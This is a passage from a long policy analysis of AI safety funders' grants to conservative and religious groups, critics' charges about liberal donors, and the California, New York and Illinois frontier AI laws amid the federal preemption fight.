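Published grants show only part of how funders treated conservative groups. A single grant to a conservative group refutes the claim that a donor never makes them. Grant records can also show when a donor left and whether another took over. They omit proposals that staff rejected and projects that nobody proposed. Open Philanthropy could have filled some of this gap, without naming applicants, by publishing how many right-of-center proposals it received each year, how many passed its review and who funded them.

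In October 2025, Good Ventures partially reversed its earlier limit and reopened some conservative AI policy work to funding. If the limit had deterred founders, good proposals should have become more common afterwards. But conservatives were taking more interest in AI for other reasons by then, so a rise would not settle whether the limit had this effect unless founders said what had changed their minds.

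### The Foundation for American Innovation

Several grants to conservative or religious recipients have a published donor and at least an approximate sum and date:

| Recipient | Donor | Sum | Date | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation for American Innovation | Good Ventures | $552,500 | June 2023 | Policy research and advocacy on AI safety |
| Foundation for American Innovation | Good Ventures | $423,500 | July 2024 | The same work, as an "exit grant" |
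| Foundation for American Innovation | Jaan Tallinn | $518,000 (recommended) | 2025 | General support |
| Institute for Family Studies | Future of Life Institute | $550,000 | 2025 | "Pro-Family, Pro-Human AI" project |
| Institute for Security and Technology | Future of Life Institute | $242,981 | 2025 | Materials on AI for religious communities |
| Sixteen religious projects | Future of Life Institute | $30,000–300,000 each, up to $1.5 million planned | 2026 | Education and outreach within each faith |

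Grants to the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a technology think tank, are clear examples of a safety-aligned funder supporting a right-of-center group. FAI belongs to the State Policy Network, a coalition of more than 200 conservative and libertarian think tanks. Open Philanthropy's *Foundation for American Innovation AI Safety Policy Advocacy* describes the first grant as funding work "intended to improve AI safety". Good Ventures' *Foundation for American Innovation* (2024) gives the same purpose for the second, which came a month after Good Ventures announced that it was leaving some fields.

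Good Ventures paid a right-of-center group to do advocacy on AI in 2023, so Habryka's description cannot have been true of Good Ventures then. But it had already made its exit grant to the group by the time Muehlhauser wrote that the boundaries were far from a general ban. Neither grant description gives a reason for the exit. The most likely reason is the group's politics, because Berger's later list of areas that Good Ventures was reopening included conservative AI policy.

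Tallinn's funding suggests that Muehlhauser was right about other donors, at least in this case. The 2025 recommendation was larger than Good Ventures' exit grant and was not restricted to AI. It may not all have reached FAI, since the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* warns that Tallinn might not complete some grants that are difficult to arrange. In *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round*, the fund also named FAI among the organisations that could use more money. It is not publicly known whether Muehlhauser's team played any part in Tallinn's decision.

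The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, also reported on the grants. In *AI Claims Political Neutrality—but ‘Election Safeguards’ Partners Are Flush With Left-Leaning Cash*, Lucas (2026) looked into FAI because it was advising Anthropic on how Claude should handle elections. Lucas counted two grants from Coefficient Giving totaling $976,000, the same total as the two Good Ventures grants. This suggests that Coefficient Giving had published no new grant to FAI by May 2026, seven months after Good Ventures said it was open to such work again.

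Some of Lucas's other figures do not match the donors' own. He dated a $1.7 million grant from the David and Lucile Packard Foundation to 2024. The Packard Foundation's *The Foundation for American Innovation* (2025) dates it to 2025 and describes its purpose as a project on the future of the federal government, which has no evident connection with AI safety. Lucas also reported gifts of $225,000 and $125,000 from the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation in 2024. The Hewlett Foundation's *Foundation for American Innovation* (2024) lists $165,000 that June for a podcast on political realignment. The figures may differ because Lucas counted payments and Hewlett counted awards. Hewlett also supported FAI's efforts to modernise Congress. Adding these sums together as liberal money for AI regulation would greatly overstate what FAI received for that purpose.

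FAI also has conservative donors. Lucas reports that the Lynde and Harry Bradley Foundation and the Sarah Scaife Foundation each gave it more than $300,000 a year in 2023 and 2024. Their combined total was over $1.2 million, more than Good Ventures paid in those two years. Zach Graves, FAI's president, told Lucas that no single funder supplied over 10% of its revenue, and that its work helped shape funders' thinking, "not the other way around".

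The 10% claim is easy to check against a tax filing. Packard's grant runs for two years, so if FAI counts half of it in each, FAI's revenue has to exceed $8.5 million a year for the claim to hold. The claim about who influences whom is harder to check, and a think tank's president would probably make it even if it were false. Still, unlike Wild Animal Initiative, FAI had a mix of donors that would have let it refuse Good Ventures' money and survive.

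### Families, churches and the Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute was not similarly reluctant to fund groups on the right. Its largest grant to such a group went to the Institute for Family Studies, which works on marriage, child well-being, parenting and the role of technology in family life. The Future of Life Institute's *Institute for Family Studies* (2026) describes the aim as "guiding AI development to protect human and family interests". The group is conservative more in its subject than in its party politics, and the funder praised it for research that people of different ideologies respect. The Future of Life Institute's *2025 Grants* dates the award to 2025, but the announcement that gives the sum is dated 17 July 2026.

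Religious outreach fits the four practices less well, because many religious groups are not conservative. The sixteen projects in the Future of Life Institute's *Request for Proposals on religious projects* include several that many American conservatives would identify with. The Gospel Coalition, a leading evangelical website, will cover AI in a podcast, a women's conference and training for ministry leaders. New Polity, a Catholic media organisation, will hold an event in Washington. A Latter-day Saint project will host a conference and start a multifaith AI council in Utah. Other projects involve Reform rabbis in the United States, Islamic scholars in the Middle East and North Africa, and a Hindu initiative in India.

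The institute bars recipients from spending this money on lobbying, political candidates or arguing for positions unrelated to AI. It required applicants to propose "red lines" that AI developers must not cross. Each group could choose its own lines, but the institute offered as a model a May 2025 letter in which evangelical leaders asked the President for powerful AI tools and rejected autonomous, smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control. It also referred applicants to its own position on AI so that they could "assess alignment".

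A critic could make a stronger case from these conditions than from anything in Moskovitz's donation history. They do not dictate what a pastor preaches, but a pastor who thinks fears about superhuman AI are foolish has little reason to apply. An earlier programme, *Multistakeholder Engagement for Safe and Prosperous AI*, was more explicit. The Future of Life Institute told applicants that it was unlikely to fund projects "dismissive of the enormous implications and risks" of powerful AI. Most advocacy funders, including the Ford and Bradley foundations, choose people who already agree with them, but this makes the grants poor evidence of what religious conservatives in general think.

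That earlier programme offered up to $5 million, with a promise to prioritise bipartisanship and a warning against "overly partisan" projects. Its fourteen recipients included trade unions, parents, students, creative workers and Buddhists, and none of the project descriptions presents a group as conservative. The closest was the Institute for Security and Technology, a nonpartisan body that used its grant to work with the group AI and Faith. *IST and AI and Faith launch Religious Voices and Responsible AI Initiative* (2025) describes the partners' plan to give pastors, imams and religious educators practical tools for helping their communities with AI. The promise of bipartisanship did not bring in conservatives, whom the Future of Life Institute reached by choosing the Institute for Family Studies and opening a programme only for religious groups.

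Little of this outreach counts as an adaptation to attacks on donors. Muehlhauser's team had been searching for conservatives for years before he wrote about it. Applications to the Future of Life Institute's first programme closed two weeks after Trump's inauguration, so the institute must have planned it earlier, and the reason it gave was that too few kinds of people had a say in AI policy. The need for Republican votes would have been a sufficient motive in 2025 even if Moskovitz had been unknown. Muehlhauser expected the "incoming GOP trifecta", the party's control of the presidency and both houses of Congress, to lead grantees to talk to Republicans more.

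### Conservatives in nonpartisan groups

The Alliance for Secure AI is a nonprofit that tries to educate policymakers and the public about advanced AI. Brendan Steinhauser, its founder and chief executive, was an early organiser of the Tea Party movement and ran campaigns for Senator John Cornyn and Representatives Dan Crenshaw and Michael McCaul, according to the encyclopedia article *Alliance for Secure AI*. The group opposed the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws and Trump's December 2025 order on the same subject. It has criticised Meta and OpenAI over harm to children and runs a website that counts jobs lost to AI.

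Steinhauser's career is far better documented than his group's donors. The charity database GuideStar lists the group as Future Tech Insights Inc, which is the name to look for in tax filings. Until a filing or a donor's own record gives a name, a sum and a date, nobody can use the Alliance as an example of a conservative group bought with liberal money or of one that did without it. Its leadership is genuinely conservative, however, because Steinhauser was working for Republicans long before AI safety funders had any money to spend on them.

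Humans First is a stronger example for the critics. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, a hostile article in a partisan newsletter, reports that Oliver Zhang and Arunim Agarwal incorporated the group while they worked at the Center for AI Safety. Joe Allen, a correspondent for Steve Bannon's programme War Room, joined as a co-founder and later became a senior fellow. The group called itself a movement of everyday people. According to the newsletter, its early Instagram account showed almost nobody except staff of EA-aligned organisations, and its website did not name Zhang or Agarwal.

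If that is accurate, people who attended one of the group's town halls had good reason to feel misled. The article's evidence about funding is much weaker. It reports that Coefficient Giving has given more than $12 million to the Center for AI Safety, but it documents no grant from either organization to Humans First and no payment to Allen. It also describes the whole effort as a plan for censorship, based on its interpretation of the word "safety", but cites no proposal from Humans First to control political speech.

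The same article covers the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck signed alongside the trade union federation AFL-CIO and the Progressive Democrats of America. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had invited Allen to a private meeting in Manhattan and then to the January 2026 conference in New Orleans, where about 90 political and civic leaders produced the declaration. *FLI announces 16 grants for problem solving AI* lists Governor Ron DeSantis's instruction to Florida agencies to work with the institute on protecting families from AI harm, which was announced in March 2026, the same month as the declaration. Both are alliances on a statement. Organising the conference gave the institute some influence over the declaration's text, but neither Bannon nor DeSantis needed its help to find an audience.

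### The charge that liberal money buys conservative voices

In April 2026 two attacks on this money appeared within days of each other. The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026) concerned Encode and the Secure AI Project, which were promoting AI bills in Republican states. Later that month the Bull Moose Project, a populist conservative group, published a report on effective altruist donors and Anthropic. Combining the two gives an argument like this:

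1. The main donors to AI safety are liberals who want Democrats to win.
2. They pay organisations or people whom Republicans trust as fellow conservatives.
3. The payments change what those conservatives say about AI, and especially about preemption.
4. Republicans hear the result without knowing who paid for it.
5. Republican support for AI regulation is therefore partly a product of liberal money, and the party should discount it.

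The premise about the donors is true of Moskovitz, who gave $38 million to a super PAC supporting Kamala Harris in 2024, according to a Financial Times figure that Lucas cites. It fits the others less well. By 2025, the largest documented sums for conservative work on AI came from Tallinn, an Estonian, and from the Future of Life Institute, whose biggest gift came from Buterin. The critics focus on Moskovitz, the one large donor who had decided not to fund some of this work himself, and whose foundation made its last known grant to FAI in 2024.

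FAI and the Institute for Family Studies satisfy the second premise, but the Examiner's own examples, Encode and the Secure AI Project, do not. Both call themselves nonpartisan, and the newspaper's evidence is that their staff and donors lean left. In 2024 Encode received $125,000 from Hopelab, part of the network of the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, and $100,000 from the Heising-Simons Foundation. Nick Beckstead, who runs the Secure AI Project, spent seven years at Open Philanthropy, and his group does not publish its donors. Their work with Republican legislators is better classed with briefings and alliances on a bill. Encode also gave $10,000 to the campaign of a Republican state representative in Utah shortly before he introduced a bill it supported. This was a campaign donation rather than a charitable grant, and it is more reasonable to be suspicious of it.

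To connect these groups with conservatives, the Examiner quotes Mike Watson of the Capital Research Center, which monitors nonprofits. Watson was writing in 2021, before Encode or anyone else was promoting these bills. He saw nothing inherently wrong with a conservative group taking liberal money or departing from conservative orthodoxy, but wrote that "skepticism is warranted" when "nominal conservatives start rushing to the left" as the money arrives. His rule is still sensible, but applying it requires evidence that conservatives moved left as the money arrived.

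Neither of the Examiner's articles names a conservative who changed position after a grant. A proper test of FAI would compare what its staff published on AI before June 2023, during the two grants and after Good Ventures left. If they held their views because of the money, they should have drifted back toward their earlier views once it stopped, unless Tallinn's support replaced it. The Institute for Family Studies already worked on children and technology, so it did not have to change its position to worry about chatbots. A grant can still affect a group without changing anyone's mind, by paying for a second researcher on one subject and none on another.

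Some prominent conservative opponents of the AI companies reached their views without any grant that the critics have identified. The Dossier concedes this about Bannon and Beck, whose doubts it traces to years of commentary on transhumanism and the power of Silicon Valley. It accuses Tegmark's coalition of having "harvested" these views but says the coalition "didn't build" them. By January 2026 the Institute for Family Studies' *Inside Conservative Coalitions Battling AI Policy* (2026) was describing several conservative coalitions competing for influence over AI, and Bannon called the fight over regulation one of the most intense facing the administration. The Senate could not have rejected the 2025 moratorium without Republican votes, and Republican state lawmakers have resisted the White House since. Donors who spent a few million dollars on conservative groups may have made this opposition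 louder and better informed, but they probably didn't create it.

Some funders and groups disclosed much more than others. Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy published their grants to FAI, which allowed Lucas to add them up, and FAI told him that it had donors on both sides. The Future of Life Institute also named its grantees, though slowly. By contrast, the Secure AI Project's donors are unnamed, and the Humans First website doesn't list its founders. The Examiner also found that Encode's leader had removed from her LinkedIn page an internship with a left-wing Democratic congresswoman, and that Encode's old posts criticising immigration enforcement were gone. These changes could have many explanations, but an obvious one is that Encode is courting Republicans.

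A Republican who learns that a liberal foundation paid for a paper on AI and children has reason to read it more carefully and perhaps look for a second opinion, but the funding does not show that the paper is wrong. Dismissing arguments because of who funds them would also mean dismissing those of regulation's opponents, who include technology companies with far more money at stake. For *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy*, Transformer asked Nathan Leamer, a persistent critic of these funders, who paid for three groups connected with him. He did not provide a list, and replied that Transformer itself had taken Open Philanthropy's money. That was true, and Transformer publishes its donors.

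### The Bull Moose Project's figures

The Bull Moose Project's *The $43 Billion Machine* claims that a small network of donors has "deployed" $5.9 billion and committed another $37.8 billion, and that 99.8% of its $611 million in political giving went to Democrats. The network includes Moskovitz, Bankman-Fried, LinkedIn founder Reid Hoffman, Netflix founder Reed Hastings and the people behind Anthropic. The report's summary names no conservative grantee. It supports the claim that these donors favor Democrats but doesn't address whether they are buying conservative support, though people quote it as evidence that they are.

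Coefficient Giving's grants make up $3.9 billion of the $5.9 billion, or about two-thirds. The $3.9 billion is roughly right, since Coefficient Giving had directed more than $4 billion by June 2025, according to the encyclopedia article *Coefficient Giving*. But by Muehlhauser's account, far more of its money had gone to global health than to AI, so much of the money counted as part of the "machine" pays for things like malaria nets.

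The owners of the $37.8 billion have promised it but have not yet given most of it. The summary links the sum to the Anthropic co-founders' pledges. Its value will change with Anthropic's share price, and the pledges do not commit the money to AI policy or to any political party.

The claims grew as they were repeated. The Bull Moose Project's own press release turned the $5.9 billion that donors had "deployed" into $6 billion spent "in support of Democrats and left-wing causes", and the pledges into $40 billion for a campaign to manipulate public opinion. In the summary, political giving was $611 million, about a tenth of the money already spent. The New York Post then reported that the donors had given $611 million to candidates, dark money groups and AI safety organisations, and that 99.8% of the candidates were Democrats. The article presented a share of the dollars as a share of the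 candidates and mixed charities in with campaigns.

Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, a blogger's commentary, calls the Post's version deceptive. It adds that the Bull Moose Project shares an address and has financial ties with the Conservative Partnership Institute, which a former Trump chief of staff oversees. Those ties don't refute Bull Moose's arithmetic, just as Moskovitz's donations don't refute a paper by FAI. The figure for party giving may well be accurate, and safety groups that want Republican help will have to accept it. It covers a few rich people's spending of their own money on elections, and a Republican legislator can reasonably ask a visiting advocate whether any of them pays her salary.

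## Moving from Washington to the state capitols

While some safety groups courted Republicans in Congress, others won laws in states governed by Democrats. A venue shift is a move by advocates to a different level of government, where they think they are more likely to succeed. Between September 2025 and July 2026, the governors of California, New York and Illinois signed laws on the most powerful AI models, but Congress passed nothing comparable.

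### What a state can offer

A bill needs fewer supporters to pass in a state than in Congress. In Congress, a contested bill needs a majority of the House, usually 60 of the 100 senators, and the president's signature. In California, it needs 41 of the 80 Assembly members, 21 of the 40 state senators and the governor's signature, and Democrats held both chambers and the governorship. But a governor's veto can undo years of work, and governors turned out to be harder to persuade than legislators.

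A large state can also bind companies everywhere. *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (Crowell & Moring) points out that the three states' laws cover any developer whose models people in those states can use, which in practice means every major developer in the world. A company that kept its models out of California would lose a huge market. People in other states can also read the safety plan a company publishes for California. *Technology Federalism* (Kohler 2025) uses the phrase "California Effect" for the state's long record of setting standards that spread beyond its borders, in fields from the environment to consumer protection.

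Once a state passes a law, legislators in other states can copy it. The law also gives its defenders leverage in Congress, because companies facing several state laws want a single national rule and may accept stricter duties to get one. But a company that faces a tougher bill in a second state can ask for the first state's weaker text in the name of consistency, as companies did in New York.

### Did the backlash cause the shift?

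The state campaign began too early for the shift in federal politics to have caused it. Scott Wiener, a California state senator from San Francisco, proposed his first AI safety bill in September 2023, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Politico published its investigation of Open Philanthropy's fellows a month later. Wiener's first bill only stated his intentions, and he introduced the full version, SB 1047, on 7 February 2024, when Joe Biden was still president.

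Senator Scott Wiener's office wrote in *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence* that Congress was "paralyzed" and that the future of Biden's executive order was in doubt. This stated reason for acting at the state level had nothing to do with donors. States had responded to a slow Congress this way before. Kohler counts at least nineteen that had adopted broad consumer privacy laws since 2018, without help from AI safety funders.

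Trouble in Washington contributed to the growth of state work, even before Trump returned. Politico's *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* describes companies persuading members of Congress that they didn't need to crack down on advanced AI. After January 2025 a federal safety law became even less likely, and a group with a few lobbyists had good reason to send them to Albany or Springfield.

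Even this growth is weak evidence that groups were adapting to the backlash. The administration opposed safety regulation regardless of who funded the groups advocating it, so a group with only uncontroversial donors would have met the same resistance in Washington and had the same reason to turn to the states. To show that attacks on donors also mattered, someone would need to find a funder or grantee that chose the states because federal officials had objected to its donors.

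### SB 1047 and its veto

SB 1047 applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, which Wiener's office expected to cost over $100 million each. No existing model was that large. Developers would have had to test such a model before releasing it, protect it from theft, write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down. They would also have had a duty of care to avoid causing or materially enabling a catastrophe, and the state's attorney general could have sued them. The bill also provided for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups.

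In California, a bill's author is a legislator, and its "sponsors" are outside organisations that promote it and often help write it. SB 1047 had three sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice (now Encode) and Economic Security California Action. The Action Fund is the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, according to the public broadcaster KQED. Its senior policy counsel, Nathan Calvin, argued that people could support the bill without believing in murderous machines, because AI could also help hackers or foreign states attack infrastructure or make biological weapons. Teri Olle, the director of Economic Security California Action, focused instead on the AI market, which she said "a handful of corporate actors" dominated, and praised CalCompute as a way to open it up.

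The state Senate passed SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1, and the bill survived several rounds of revision and fierce opposition from industry. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill singled out models by their cost and size. He argued that a small, specialised model might be just as dangerous and escape the law, while a large one would face strict rules even for harmless uses. But he agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe, and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did nothing.

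Newsom's objection to size thresholds was probably not decisive, because a year later he signed a bill that used the same computing threshold and exempted smaller companies from most of its duties. The new bill only partly addressed his objection, by having a state agency review the definitions every year. The larger difference was that, unlike the earlier bill, it did not make developers liable for failing to take reasonable care.

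### What California settled for

After the veto, Newsom appointed a group of experts, who published their recommendations in June 2025. Wiener then expanded a bill, SB 53, to carry them out. Encode AI (2025) welcomed the new text on 9 July, eight days after the US Senate had refused to block state AI laws. The experts' report is enough to explain the timing, although a federal ban would have made expanding the bill largely pointless.

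SB 53 relies on disclosure. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations has to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it, but the state sets no standard for the plan. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction, committing serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. Developers must also publish a report on each new model and tell the state about serious incidents, including some cases where a model deceives its developer outside a test. The law protects employees who work on these risks if they report dangers.

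The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called this "a very light-touch approach" and listed what Wiener had given up to reduce opposition. Among other things, he:

- dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030;
- raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million;
- cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million;
- limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that had already caused harm;
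- removed contractors from the protections for whistleblowers;
- kept companies' assessments of models they use internally out of public view;
- stopped cities and counties from regulating frontier models themselves.

The bill's supporters accepted the last of these, agreeing to preemption of local law while they were fighting preemption of state law in Washington. They could consistently believe that a state is big enough to regulate AI companies and a city is not. But their agreement shows that they objected to what they would lose under federal preemption, not to preemption itself.

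Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored both SB 1047 and SB 53. The Secure AI Project replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund as a sponsor of SB 53. The Action Fund may have stepped aside so that its links with effective altruism wouldn't hurt the bill, which would be an adaptation to the backlash, but there is no direct evidence of this. Economic Security California Action's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025) presents the signing as the end of a multi-year campaign.

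Encode also helped to organise more than 20 technology and youth safety groups in support. In a letter to Newsom, the groups compared AI to social media and argued that early guardrails would have made children safer. Anthropic supported the bill, and in KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* a spokesperson for Meta calls the law "a positive step". The law creates duties where there were none, though critics can reasonably ask how much it achieves if Meta likes it. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes it as the first enforceable framework in the country for the most advanced AI systems.

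### New York copies California

New York's legislature had already passed a stronger bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, by Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required an outside audit every year. New York bills do not list outside sponsors as California's do, so it is harder to document the part that groups backed by safety funders played in drafting this one. Bores later ran for Congress, and groups on both sides of the AI debate spent heavily on the race.

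Governor Kathy Hochul took up the bill in December 2025. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reports that she replaced its text with California's, almost word for word. Technology lobbyists had argued for uniform rules across the states. Her offer appeared final, but City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) records several concessions that Gounardes and Bores won. Developers must report a serious incident, or one they reasonably believe has happened, within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. A new state office oversees the law and can write further rules. Hochul signed the bill on 19 December, and the legislature passed the agreed amendments the following year.

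The sponsors lost more than they recovered. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the bill lost its ban on dangerous releases, its audits and its special protections for whistleblowers, and that its largest penalties fell from $30 million to $3 million. The original bill had also covered companies based on their spending on computing. The revenue test that replaced this may leave out well-funded start-ups that sell little, and Chinese developers, whose revenues are generally lower.

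Bores nonetheless said that the deal had moved the law "beyond SB 53" and proved that California's law was not the ceiling. The New York law did go further on reporting and penalties. On most other points, SB 53 set the limit, because Hochul could copy a finished, milder law and say she was following the country's leader on AI regulation.

### Illinois restores the audits

Illinois, the next state to act, went further. Its SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, adds a yearly independent audit of whether a company is following its own safety plan. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights notes in *Show Your Work* (2026) that New York had dropped a similar requirement after months of negotiation under heavy industry influence.

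| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025, amended March 2026 | July 2026 |
| Independent audits | None | None | Every year |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | $3 million per violation |
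| Special whistleblower protections | Yes | No | Yes |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Mostly January 2028 |

State Senator Mary Edly-Allen and Representative Daniel Didech, both Democrats, sponsored the Illinois bill, and the legislature passed it almost unanimously. The Secure AI Project supported the bill. Its policy director, Scott Wisor, argues in *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill* that AI companies had until then been evaluating their own safety. Anthropic was the first AI laboratory to support the bill and sent representatives to the signing.

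Some supporters also helped change the bill. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that amendments addressed concerns from Senate Republicans, Anthropic, the state's emergency agency and "Secure AI", presumably the Secure AI Project. The amendments specified who may act as an auditor, what an audit covers and how auditors protect trade secrets. Lawmakers also delayed the main duties by a year and made clear that private citizens could not sue under the law.

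TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations". A company audited against its own plan can also pass easily if the plan is vague. Wisor expected the companies to turn to the large accounting firms. Those firms' reputations depend on not approving everything, but they have little experience judging whether a model could help somebody build a weapon. Still, an auditor may find a broken promise that the public would otherwise never have heard about.

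Lawmakers estimate that the three states have about a fifth of the country's population but 40% of its AI market, according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). They hoped this would make their rules a national standard in practice.

### Who pays the backers

The published funding records do not justify calling these "EA-funded laws". Open Philanthropy's documented grants to the Center for AI Safety went to the charity, and do not show who paid for its separate lobbying arm. Encode's known donors do not give mainly to reduce catastrophic risk from AI, and the Secure AI Project does not name its donors.

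Money for state work has nevertheless grown. PYMNTS's *States Defy Washington, Tech Lobby as Voter Backlash Fuels AI Regulation*, summarising a Politico report of 2 September 2026, says that groups favouring tougher rules could now afford a lasting presence in the statehouses. Some of these groups had support connected to Anthropic. Industry critics accused the company of seeking rules that would hurt its competitors. Anthropic answered that its proposals covered only companies earning more than $500 million a year and would not burden start-ups.

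The revenue threshold is a good answer to the fear that these laws protect large companies from small ones. Anthropic could still gain an advantage over large rivals that take safety less seriously, since they would have more work to do to comply. But Kohler notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had their own safety frameworks, so Anthropic's advantage over them is probably small. Voters could still judge the groups' advice better if each group disclosed how much Anthropic-linked money it had, if any.

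### The fight over preemption

Every state law made decisions in Washington more important, because Congress could override them all. House Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into their 2025 budget bill. The version that reached the Senate would have cut off states that did not comply from $500 million in new broadband funding, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*.

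On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, made the motion. According to the Cato Institute, she said the provision could let technology companies "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". She also thought Congress had proved that it could not legislate on new technology. The reasons she gave did not include catastrophic risk. Governors, attorneys general and state lawmakers also opposed the moratorium, so safety groups can claim only part of the credit for its removal.

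The margin probably exaggerates how strongly senators felt. Both sides had lobbied hard for months, and Politico's *Trump and Big Tech lose in the latest jockeying over AI regulation* reports that Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main supporter in the Senate, was already threatening to bring it back. Akin's *Politico AI/Tech Summit* (2025) reports that in September a White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, said the administration did not want California setting AI rules for the whole country. Quinlan's *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025) reports that Republicans were circulating new language by November. An attempt to attach that language to a defence bill failed.

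Safety groups could not leave Washington, because Congress could preempt the state laws they supported. To protect a California law, they had to find votes among senators from Texas and Tennessee, and do it again whenever somebody revived the moratorium on state AI laws. The Alliance for Secure AI, for example, campaigned against federal preemption while other groups worked in the states. Small organisations had to decide how to divide their staff between federal and state work.

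On 11 December 2025 President Trump tried to curb state AI laws by executive order, after Congress had refused to do so by legislation. He told the attorney general to set up a task force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws in court, and told the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome. States with "onerous" laws would lose access to part of a federal broadband programme. The White House said it would not target laws protecting children or preventing fraud.

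An executive order cannot repeal a state law, as Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, pointed out within days, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The order could only threaten lawsuits and the loss of money, and the government was slow to act on either. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported that three steps due on 11 March 2026 had still not appeared in late April. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after Trump signed his order.

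Reports differ on whether the Justice Department sued over state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast mentions suits by the department and Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's law on AI and discrimination. The Associated Press in June and Politico in September reported that the administration had not brought its threatened challenges. None of these reports describes a federal suit against the safety laws in California, New York or Illinois. Colorado replaced its law with a milder one in May 2026, before any court had ruled.

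### The Utah memo

The White House had more success in Utah. Doug Fiefia, a Republican member of the Utah House, had introduced a bill that drew on the California and New York laws. It would have required AI companies to publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect employees who disclosed problems. According to Levy (2026), in *Just months after Trump warned states not to regulate AI*, the White House sent Utah lawmakers a memo during the 2026 session saying it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, and Fiefia withdrew it.

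Melissa McKay of the Child First Policy Center, a Utah group, told Axios that the memo had caused enough confusion to doom the bill (*White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny*). Her account is plausible because few Republican legislators want to vote against their own president mid-session, though she supported the bill and may have wanted somebody to blame, and industry was also lobbying against it. Similar pressure worked in Florida, where the House Speaker refused to take up Governor Ron DeSantis's AI bill and said he shared the White House's view. In Illinois, Edly-Allen told the Associated Press, "we're pretty independent".

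The administration's opposition therefore did the most damage in Republican states, where it could be effective without legal authority. This was a serious problem for safety groups, which wanted Republicans to pass laws partly to show that their cause was not a Democratic one.

Fifty Republican state lawmakers wrote to Trump that they were "deeply concerned" by officials pressing Utah and other states to abandon AI bills. They argued that state laws on AI were consistent with conservative principles. One of them, Thad Claggett of Ohio, said he would wait until his own AI bill was ready before asking the White House for its opinion. In Utah, safety advocates paid for billboards attacking David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI.

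### The states return

By September 2026 the memo and the executive order had lost much of their force. Fiefia had beaten a state senator backed by a technology-funded political network, and said he would revive his bill. Massachusetts was considering a safety bill that might be stronger than Illinois's, and California's legislature was again working on audits. Lawmakers in Utah and South Carolina were renewing their efforts to protect children online. More state AI bills had appeared in 2026 than in 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that Levy cites.

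Safety funders were not responsible for most of this activity. Many of the new bills concerned chatbots and children, decisions about jobs, or data centres, and lawmakers were responding to voters who had become much more worried about AI. Jeremy Kudon, who runs an industry group, told Politico that legislators were more attracted to the issue as polling on AI grew more negative. Groups with a permanent presence in the statehouses did not create that interest, but they could turn it into a safety law.

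In response, many technology companies stopped trying to prevent state laws and began asking states to make their laws consistent. OpenAI promoted what it called "reverse federalism", in which states would align around a common safety standard.

The companies' strongest argument is the cost of complying with many different rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that CCIA, an industry group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. The group also estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, but nearly all of that is extra tax revenue from an assumed rise in AI use. Its chief executive, Matt Schruers, argues more convincingly that some laws require websites to verify users' ages while others limit the personal data they could use to do it.

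That objection is weaker against the three safety laws, which share most of their definitions. Cooley thinks companies could use one compliance programme for both California and New York if they allow for the differences. In New York, achieving this consistency meant dropping the audits that safety advocates wanted.

### A deal the alliance could not accept

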